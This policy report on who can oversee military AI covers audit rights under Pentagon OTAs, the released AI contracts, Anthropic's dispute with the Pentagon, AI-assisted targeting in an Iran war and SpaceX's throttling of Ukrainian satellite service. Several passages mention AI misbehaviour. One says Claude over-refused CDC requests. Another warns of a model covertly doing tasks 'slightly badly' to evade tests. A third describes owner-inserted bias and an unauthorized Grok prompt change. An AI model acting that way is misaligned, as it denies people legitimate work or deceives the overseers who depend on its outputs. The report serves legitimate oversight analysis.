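A reviewer without a clearance can still get some useful answers. For example, a cleared official could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the classified copy's weights and compare it with that of the model the auditor tested. A match would show that the weights were identical, but not that the instructions, filters or connected tools were. The agency might refuse even this comparison if it considered the model's version number sensitive.

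### Whether government overseers fill the gap

Several public bodies have the legal right to see much of the evidence, but so far they have mostly examined how the government buys and manages AI rather than how the developers' models behave. This weakens the argument the Pentagon could make against outside auditors, that cleared people inside the government already oversee these systems.

The Pentagon's inspector general can obtain the department's records and subpoena documents and testimony from companies. A statute grants these powers, so a company cannot negotiate them away in a contract. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but then has to tell Congress. In a 2020 audit of AI projects, the inspector general found that Pentagon offices and contractors had not consistently applied security controls. The New York Times reported in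 December 2024 that the inspector general was reviewing whether Musk and SpaceX had followed the reporting rules that come with security clearances.

In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. The dismissals covered many agencies, so they are not evidence of an attempt to protect SpaceX. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, which gives their successors reason to doubt their own job security.

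The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at AI purchases more broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how agencies bought AI and whether they recorded what they learned. GAO staff used a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon to choose cases, so classification did not keep them out altogether. They reviewed 13 acquisitions, four of them at the Pentagon, by analyzing contracts and program documents and interviewing officials. The contracts in the sample dated from February 2025 or earlier, before the Pentagon made its agreements with xAI and three other AI developers that July.

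GAO's access is weaker at intelligence agencies, which can resist requests about intelligence activities. House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half for fiscal 2026, but Congress kept it at about $812 million.

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether major weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, and its director has a legal right to the department's relevant records. The office is therefore well placed to test, for example, whether officers under pressure accept an AI system's suggested targets too readily. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Even at its old size, the office concentrated on major programs, and a general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys as a service may never become one.

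CAISI is the only one of these bodies whose main job is to test frontier models. It has tested American and Chinese models, but it needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased ones and permission to enter a military network. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, while the British institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers, since they can issue subpoenas and withhold money. Members of Congress do not need clearances, although their staff do. A committee's minority usually cannot issue a subpoena, which is why Himes could only write to Musk about the loss of Starshield service in Ukraine. His party, the Democrats, won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will gain that power in January 2027. Committees will still have few people who can judge a technical answer. Congress closed its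 Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now relies heavily on GAO for technical help.

Agencies that buy AI are also short of experts. Officials at all five agencies that GAO selected for interviews said that limited access to specialists, such as data scientists and software engineers, made it harder to buy AI. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency chose an existing contract to save time. They then could not require the supplier to keep testing its product after the award, so a later inspector would have had fewer test results to review.

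### Audit rights under other transaction agreements

The powers of GAO and the Pentagon's auditors to demand information from a company also depend on the kind of agreement it signed. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a contract that falls outside the usual federal procurement rules. Congress created OTAs partly to attract companies that do not want to adopt the government's accounting systems or give up rights to their inventions. The July 2025 agreements with the four AI developers were OTAs, each worth up to $200 million.

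The Pentagon has come to rely on other transaction agreements (OTAs). It committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025, the defense secretary made OTAs the default for many software projects.

The audit statute for ordinary defense contracts (on govinfo.gov) lets the Pentagon's contract auditors subpoena records that they have a right to examine. Prototype OTAs fall under a different law in the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The table uses the version that includes amendments up to December 2024.

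| | Ordinary contract, awarded without sealed bids | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|
| GAO may examine company records | Generally yes | Yes, if payments exceed $5 million, with exceptions |
| GAO may interview current employees | Yes, about the contract | Not guaranteed by the statute |
| Pentagon contract auditors may subpoena records | Yes, if they have a right to audit them | Not provided in the statute; other access depends on the agreement |
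| Time limit for GAO | Three years after final payment | Three years after final payment |

The exceptions matter more for AI developers than for older defense companies. GAO's clause does not apply to a company that had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year, which could exempt an AI developer on its first large government deal. If a company's only government agreements in that year were OTAs or similar arrangements, GAO can examine only the types of records that the government could examine under those agreements. Narrow audit terms in one deal can therefore limit GAO's access in the next.

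SpaceX has long held ordinary government contracts, so it probably could not use these exceptions for the whole company. But the exceptions can also apply to a "subordinate element" of a company, and SpaceX could argue that its AI subsidiary should count separately. A reviewer should therefore ask what audit terms the signing entity had previously accepted.

The head of the contracting office can also waive GAO's clause in the public interest, after notifying Congress and GAO. The Pentagon must give the defense committees 30 days' advance notice of a prototype project only if it expects the project to cost more than $500 million. The $200 million AI agreements fell well below that threshold.

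Even basic records of OTAs can be wrong. For fiscal 2023, the Pentagon reported 48 standard production contracts that followed prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts. The Pentagon also makes many OTAs through consortia, groups of companies with a manager that distributes the work. In 395 of the 2,431 records GAO checked, the Pentagon had listed the manager as the supplier instead of the company doing the work. Someone searching those records for an AI developer could miss its projects.

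An OTA is not always worse for oversight. Because the two sides can start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", the Pentagon could ask for things that ordinary contracts rarely include, such as access to the model's internals, copies of safety tests and prompt reports of incidents. Ordinary audit rights mostly cover costs and performance, so they would not guarantee those things either. Officials for ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO studied planned to use standard contracts for production, partly because these gave them a better view of costs. That is a reason to prefer standard contracts when the worry is overpayment, but it has little bearing on which kind of agreement is better for AI safety.

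### What six reviewers can see at an example company

Suppose a company like SpaceX supplies an adapted version of its model for a secret-level Pentagon network under a prototype OTA that includes GAO's clause. No special access program is involved. The auditor the company hired under the Accord has no clearance. The congressional committee's majority wants to investigate.

Each cell in the table gives the main obstacle:

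- "Law" means that the reviewer has no right to the evidence without the government's permission.
- "Staff" means that the reviewer has a right to it, or the power to demand it, but probably too few specialists to make use of it.
- "Company" means that the company can refuse.

| Evidence | Accord auditor | Inspector general | GAO | Test office | CAISI | Congressional committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
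| Independent tests of the classified version | Law | Staff | Staff | Staff | Company | Staff |
| Descriptions of its safeguards | Law | Can see | Can see | Can see | Company | Can see |
| Logs of its use | Law | Can see | Can see | Staff | Law | Staff |
| Incident reports | Law | Can see | Can see | Can see | Law | Can see |
| Company training records and staff interviews | Company | Staff | Company | Company | Company | Staff |

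Nobody independent of the company can readily obtain two of the five kinds of evidence: tests of the version the military uses, and a full account of how the company made it. Several overseers could read a description of the safeguards, but they would largely have to trust that the safeguards worked.

Of the 20 cells with an obstacle, the obstacle is a legal bar in six, a shortage of staff in eight and the company's choice in six. Classification is therefore a smaller part of the problem than it first appears, at least for a program like this one. A clearance would remove the legal bar from four cells in the auditor's column, but the company could still refuse. It would not help an inspector general who already has the right to test the model but has no staff to do it.

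The staffing entries are the least certain, because they are based on budgets, staff cuts and the kind of work each office has published. An office may have experts it does not advertise. A legislator's adviser could check by asking each office how many of its cleared employees have tested a large language model.

CAISI's entries in the table depend on the Pentagon as well as the company. If both agreed, CAISI could test the classified version, which would fill the table's most important gap without giving any private auditor a clearance. The company's staff could also agree to interviews about how they trained the model, since much of that work happens before anyone adds secret data. If a company refuses such an interview, classification is probably not the reason.

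Overseers would have less access than the table shows if the work were more secret. If an intelligence agency ran the model, GAO could lose much of its access to the logs, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. In a waived special access program, the access listed for the committee might be limited to two of its members and perhaps a few aides, and it's possible that none of them would know how to test an AI model.

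## Assessing misuse through military contracts

Outsiders who cannot observe how a military uses an AI model can sometimes read the contract for it. In the United States, the contract may contain the only specific limits on that use. The procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts, rather than laws, increasingly set the rules for military AI and may be poorly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

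A reviewer can put four questions to a contract:

- Which uses does it allow?
- Who can refuse a use?
- Who can change the model's safeguards?
- Who sees the logs?

The answers depend on one another. For example, a company may have a contractual right to object to surveillance but be unable to use it because only the military sees the logs.

### What the released documents contain

The best public evidence comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The news site The Intercept obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

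Under the agreements, the companies build prototypes for uses that range from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they can receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers about risks because they know their models best, but it needs someone else to check the answers. The agreements' audit rights mostly concern money and do not guarantee an independent check.

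The companies' past behavior did not keep them out of the program. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced all four awards on July 14, 2025, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). Grok still appeared to be calling itself "MechaHitler" that afternoon, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

Public spending records are a poor guide to the size of these deals. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement at up to $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced ceiling. The lower figure is probably the money committed so far. Sorting Pentagon contracts by that value would place one of the department's most important AI deals among its small purchases.

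The most important redaction is in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended the company's work to classified networks. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which could answer three of the four questions or none of them.

The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the companies' classified-network contracts when it published. The missing section therefore doesn't show that Google and xAI accepted less oversight. Outsiders cannot properly compare the three deals until the government releases those contracts.

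### The request for a model that rarely refuses

One of the OpenAI documents, P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver and defines them as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

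OpenAI says that the released version was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

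OpenAI's denial is specific, and the correct document would disprove it if it were false, so the phrase may well be gone. But the government redacted everything under the same heading about Mission Models in the February 27 contract, so the public can't tell what replaced the phrase.

A low refusal rate does not prove misuse, because refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

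A reviewer needs to know which refusals the developer removed. One way is to give the public and military versions the same few hundred requests, sorted by type, and compare the results. If the military version answers more questions about enemy missiles, it is doing what the customer paid for, but if it also helps compile files on American protesters, someone should be able to say who approved that change.

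### Terms that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX accepted

In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists three limits that OpenAI says it kept anyway: no mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

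OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than that list. *Our agreement with the Department of War* shows a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implies that some constrained monitoring is acceptable. The contract also bans use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of troops as police) and other laws permit it. These clauses mostly repeat existing law, so the limits might change if the law did.

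Another weak point is the personal data that intelligence agencies buy in bulk from commercial brokers. OpenAI and the Pentagon added a provision about such purchases on March 2, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how a ban on "deliberate" or "intentional" surveillance applies to Americans whose records happen to be in a large dataset. An agency could analyze millions of these records and say that it did not intend to surveil anyone.

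OpenAI relies on staff as well as contract wording to prevent misuse. It says engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract lets the engineers work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These engineers might see misuse that the company's head office could not, but their job is to make the system work for the customer, and the public text doesn't say they can stop misuse.

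Google and SpaceX have published less. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced new agreements with seven companies, including Google, SpaceX and OpenAI but not Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). *Pentagon says US military to be an 'AI-first' fighting force* counts eight companies, including Oracle, and reports that all the agreements allow any "lawful operational use".

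The table compares these terms with those Anthropic had before its dispute with the Pentagon. The Anthropic column draws on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers.

| Question | Anthropic, until February 2026 | OpenAI, classified networks | Google and SpaceX, from May 2026 |
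|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses are allowed? | Many, including offensive cyber operations; not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Lawful uses, with three limits that OpenAI says are in the contract | Any "lawful operational use" |
| Who can refuse a use? | Anthropic, but only by invoking the contract | Unclear | Not public |
| Who changes the safeguards? | Anthropic trains each new model; the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before use | Unclear; the relevant text may be redacted | Not public |
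| Who sees the logs? | Not Anthropic, which cannot view the military's prompts | Unclear; cleared OpenAI staff may see some | Not public |

The court papers on Anthropic answer more of the questions than the released contracts do. They exist because a dispute between Anthropic and the government required both to give evidence.

Grok reached the military under several names. xAI signed the July 2025 agreement, SpaceX signed the May 2026 agreement, and "Starshield AI" supplied the version that was added to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, on August 31. A reviewer should ask which agreement governs each copy of Grok, because a limit in one may not apply under another.

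### Whether a supplier can hold to its limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of what happens when a supplier insists on its own limits. The Pentagon had previously accepted those limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. At that time, Claude's military terms already barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

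In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

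Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to the military, even though the first treated it as a danger.

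Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred all military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. If Hegseth's order had taken full effect, SpaceX could not have rented computing power to Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own classified-network agreement on February 27.

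Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and misused a law meant for saboteurs.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

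In April, the Washington court had already refused to suspend that designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the decision quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to the rehearing, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other.

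The two rulings also differ on what a supplier could do to a model. The Pentagon's original memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government eventually dropped most of that argument.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". That fear is more plausible, because a supplier does decide how to train its next model. Tests by the Pentagon and its cloud companies would probably catch a model that openly refused orders, but could miss one that did certain tasks slightly badly. That is true of any supplier's model, though. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic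 in particular rested on distrust of the company.

Anthropic never agreed to give up its usage limits, but the Pentagon replaced it within hours. In the years the limits were in force, the company had no way to check whether the military obeyed them. A reviewer should treat a supplier's usage policy as a promise by the customer and ask who verifies that the customer keeps it.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

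The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Anthropic's deadline. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment for tasks that included "target identification". *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that the military mostly accessed Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company approved for classified work.

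The Intercept describes this as happening despite Hegseth's ban, but the ban allowed up to six months for a phase-out. Claude's work probably did not break Anthropic's limits either, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. An officer who uses a model to help find targets but decides what to strike is still in charge, at least formally.

Palantir's Maven system combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

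The evidence on Grok is a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, which became public through a Clean Air Act lawsuit. Accounts of the statement differ. The Debrief, a science and defense news site, says Grok assisted in launching as many as 2,000 munitions, while another account refers to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These figures are not equivalent, because forces often use several munitions on one target. "Assisting" could mean choosing targets, matching weapons to them or scheduling aircraft.

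The statement is also hard to reconcile with the *Guide*, which said in March that the military was not yet using xAI's, Google's or OpenAI's models on classified systems. The military may have begun using Grok on those systems soon afterwards, since xAI had reportedly agreed to this in February, or it may have used Grok for unclassified work. An official who wanted to show a court how much the military needs xAI would also have had a reason to describe Grok's role generously. A reviewer could settle much of this by checking when the Pentagon installed Grok on each network and reading the logs from the days of the strikes.

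If the figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is right, the pace was:

- 96 hours × 60 = 5,760 minutes
- 5,760 ÷ 2,000 = 2.9 minutes per target

Giving each target 30 minutes of human review would have taken the military 60,000 minutes, the equivalent of about ten people reviewing continuously for four days. The table compares this with Maven's reported pace.

| Reported pace | One target every | Reviewers needed at any moment, at 30 minutes each | Total staff, in eight-hour shifts |
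|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | About 10 | About 31 |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1.4 minutes | About 21 | About 63 |

A large military headquarters can find 63 analysts, and planners may have studied many of the targets long before the war. A pace like one target every three minutes therefore doesn't show whether people checked the AI's suggestions carefully or merely approved them. To find out, a reviewer would need to know how long people spent on each target and how many they rejected. If they had approved every one of 2,000 suggestions, it would be hard to believe that they had checked them properly.

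On the first day of the war, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

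He may have had no way of knowing, because Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. But if old intelligence was the cause, Anthropic's two limits would not have helped, since the attack did not involve surveillance of Americans or, as far as is known, an autonomous weapon. A more useful contract term might require the system to show the date of the evidence behind each target, warn officers when that evidence is old, and record any warning they override.

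None of these accounts says that Grok had a part in the school strike.

### When the model's maker also supplies satellites or drones

In a typical military AI system, one company makes the model, another builds the targeting software and a third runs the communications. SpaceX could supply much more of such a system by itself. Starshield satellites can track targets, Grok could interpret what they detect, and SpaceX's network could carry the resulting orders to a drone.

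Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI had entered a secretive Pentagon contest, with a $100 million prize, to develop software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones. Another team's entry reportedly included OpenAI's technology, but only to translate the commands. A company that both interprets an order and sends it to the drones has far more influence over the result than one that supplies a chatbot, although entering a contest is still far from supplying a weapon.

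Musk signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A voice-controlled swarm might be under meaningful human control if a person chose each target, but probably not if a person gave one general order and the software chose the targets. The contest rules and the test results would show which kind SpaceX was building, so a reviewer should ask for both.

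Disagreements over military use of AI may stay private when one company owns both the AI developer and the defense business. One of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic was that an executive there had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another software supplier. The remark reached officials, Amodei assured them that Anthropic had no objection, and the exchange ended up in court records. At SpaceX, a Grok engineer with the same worry would raise it with a colleague in the satellite business, and the remark might never leave the company.

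An integrated supplier may also find it harder to refuse a military use of its AI. Anthropic put its AI sales at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but SpaceX could also put its launch and satellite contracts at risk if it refused a use of Grok. However, SpaceX has more bargaining power because the government has no replacement for its rockets. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether Musk objects to the use.

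Integration could make an investigation easier in one respect. If a drone struck the wrong building, one company might hold the satellite data, the model's answer and the transmitted order, all with matching timestamps. With three suppliers, investigators would have to piece the sequence together from three sets of logs. Integration helps only if someone has the right to demand the records and the company has not deleted them.

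### Misuse by the owner

Most discussion of military AI concerns what the customer might do, but the owner of the supplier can also misuse the system.

The simplest misuse is using military information for business. Under the July 2025 agreements, the AI companies can receive briefings on missions, threats and future plans, and are asked for advice on strategy. A company that sells only AI has an incentive to recommend more AI. SpaceX could also learn before its competitors which satellites or launches the Pentagon expects to need. Federal procurement rules cover such conflicts of interest in ordinary contracts, but they do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements like these four. A reviewer should look for a clause that keeps the information away from the supplier's other divisions, and then ask who attended the briefings.

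The owner could also influence the model's answers. In May 2025, the public version of Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. There is no sign that anything similar has happened to the military version. But the incident showed that someone inside the company could bypass the normal checks and change what Grok told many people. It came to light because the public could see the replies, and far fewer people would be able to notice such a change on a classified network.

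A change that served the owner's interests could be much less obvious. Suppose an officer asks Grok to compare satellite networks for a new military base. A slight preference for Starlink would look reasonable, especially as Starlink is often the best choice. A tester could ask for the same comparison a few hundred times with the companies' names swapped and their specifications unchanged. If Grok kept preferring whichever network had the name Starlink, the tester could measure the bias but could not tell from this test whether anyone had put it there deliberately.

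A contract can make secret changes harder by letting the customer hold its own copy of the model, approve every update and keep a record of each change to the standing instructions. Claude Gov came close to this arrangement, since Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery. If Grok runs on computers that SpaceX controls, the Pentagon depends much more on SpaceX's honesty, so assessors should establish early where each military copy runs.

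### The case for leaving military limits to elected governments

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Though his post and Trump's contained insults, the argument behind them is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and cut the department's budget, but nobody elected Amodei or Musk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or condition vital technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

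People with very different politics share part of this view. Khlaaf, who worries about military AI with too few safeguards, also told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility. Many who praised Anthropic's refusal would object if Musk decided which military operations Grok could support.

A supplier's veto also has practical problems. According to a Pentagon official's sworn account, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operations. Even so, a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond, and its executives would know less about the situation than the commander.

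However, declining to sell something is different from controlling what the buyer does. In the California ruling, the court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which it quickly did. The veto argument is therefore fairly weak against Anthropic. It is much stronger against a supplier that the government cannot replace, and SpaceX fits that description better than any company that sells only AI models.

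Suppliers also have knowledge that governments need. An aircraft maker tells an air force how much weight a wing can bear, and nobody considers that a veto over military operations. Anthropic's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare was partly the same kind of technical advice. Its objection to mass surveillance was more political, since it concerned what a government should be allowed to do with a system that works. Governments have a much better claim to decide that question than to decide whether a system is reliable.

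The argument that elected governments should decide how the military uses AI also supports having legislatures set the limits. Where Congress has passed no specific law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, executive branch lawyers largely decide what the "any lawful use" rule permits. Hegseth created that rule with a memorandum, and he or a successor could change it with another. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and no supplier would lose business by insisting on them.

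## Assessing the power to cut off customers

A law can limit how the Pentagon uses a supplier's technology without requiring the supplier to keep providing it. SpaceX's customers include armies, space agencies and rival AI developers, and some could not do their work for long without the company.

To assess a supplier's power to cut off customers, a reviewer can find out, for each critical service, who can limit it, how fast they could act, and what the contract allows. The reviewer also needs to know whether the customer could tell who had limited the service, and how long it would need to find a replacement. A supplier has little power over a customer that can switch within a day, even if it can stop the service overnight. But a supplier that must give three months' notice can still demand a lot if switching would take the customer two years.

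The assessment should also cover partial limits on service. When Ukraine's army had trouble with Starshield in fall 2026, the problem mostly affected fast-moving terminals (the antenna units that connect users to the satellites). It disabled many drones but affected headquarters much less.

### The disputes of 2022

SpaceX began sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon relied on them. That October, Musk said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, then quickly changed his mind. In 2023, the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine.

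The best-known dispute concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast during a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this. Coverage there was already off, and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. He still decided alone that his company would not help with the attack, but he did not cut off a service Ukraine was using.

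In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. According to its investigation, Musk ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory in fall 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

People often confuse the two cases. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons did so in a letter to Musk (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026), where they mention earlier restrictions "near Crimea" but cite the Reuters investigation. They add that the government bought Starshield partly to have communications under its own control.

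### The October 2026 speed cap

On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian Starlink terminals began losing their connection while moving, and nobody had warned the armed forces. Stanciuc (2026) collected the early reports in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*. Connections failed at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One corps lost its link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and cancelled some missions. A commander of medium-range strikes said he had to stop flying Hornet attack drones.

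President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses to ram Russian attack drones, lost the link above 161 km/h. That is 100 miles per hour, a round number that suggests someone chose it. Ukraine also sent Starshield-connected vehicles into other European countries, where they worked normally at speed. These facts point to a deliberate setting for Ukraine rather than faulty equipment, but they do not show who was responsible.

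The cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, as Cook reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026). With the same warning time, an interceptor flying at half speed can reach half as far. Area grows with the square of distance, so a launch team can defend about a quarter of the area it could before. Russia's jet-powered drones fly at about 400 km/h, so a capped interceptor cannot chase one and has to be waiting in its path.

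Zelensky blamed the cap for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations. But Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August, so more drones would probably have gotten through even without the cap. Interception rates from the weeks before and after the cap would be better evidence of its effect.

Service had largely recovered by October 24. According to Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had called Musk and asked him to lift the limits. Trump was reportedly frustrated that the cap was still in place. US and Ukrainian officials said the system worked "more normally" soon after the call.

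### Conflicting accounts of who ordered it

Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026) summarizes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Musk ordered the limits. The Journal's sources disagreed about whether he had discussed them with Trump beforehand. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* (2026) also attributes the decision to Musk. Public statements and other reports give differing accounts.

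| Who | Account of the October limits |
|---|---|
| Musk, October 14 | The US government owns and controls Starshield; the military and ultimately the president decide any limits |
| Two US officials, to Reuters, October 15 | The order came from inside the White House |
| Trump, October 16 | He did not order the limits and did not know who had |
| Sources of The Telegraph, October 16 | Musk proposed limits to Trump; one source said Trump agreed |
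| Defense Secretary Hegseth, around October 20 | SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio, around October 21 | Access to Starlink was SpaceX's decision |
| Zelensky | The US government decided to impose the limits |

On October 24 Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). He accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". He continued to deny responsibility for limits on Starshield. Cook's *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, called the accusation "very strange". Beskrestnov said Starlink already cut out at speeds as low as 69 km/h over Ukraine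 and did not work over Russia, so Ukraine could not use it for strikes beyond the immediate front line.

Musk's admission and his denial can both be true only if the two services are separate, and in Ukraine they overlap. Himes wrote in his November letter to Musk that Ukraine's Starshield is a service the US government buys, and that it runs on the commercial Starlink satellites. He distinguished it from the satellites SpaceX is developing for the government to own. Musk's statement that the government "owned and controlled" Starshield fits those satellites much better than the service Ukraine was using.

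Because of the overlap, SpaceX could also have changed a setting on Starlink and affected Starshield users by accident. That would fit the wide range of speeds at which terminals failed, if some units were on one service and some on the other, but it would not explain why SpaceX took ten days to fix the mistake while Ukraine was complaining publicly.

### The second cap in November

The limits returned in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid (2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*) that about 10% of missions ran into them on the first day and 50% on the second, and that all missions were failing by the third day, November 12. The connection again shut off above 100 miles per hour.

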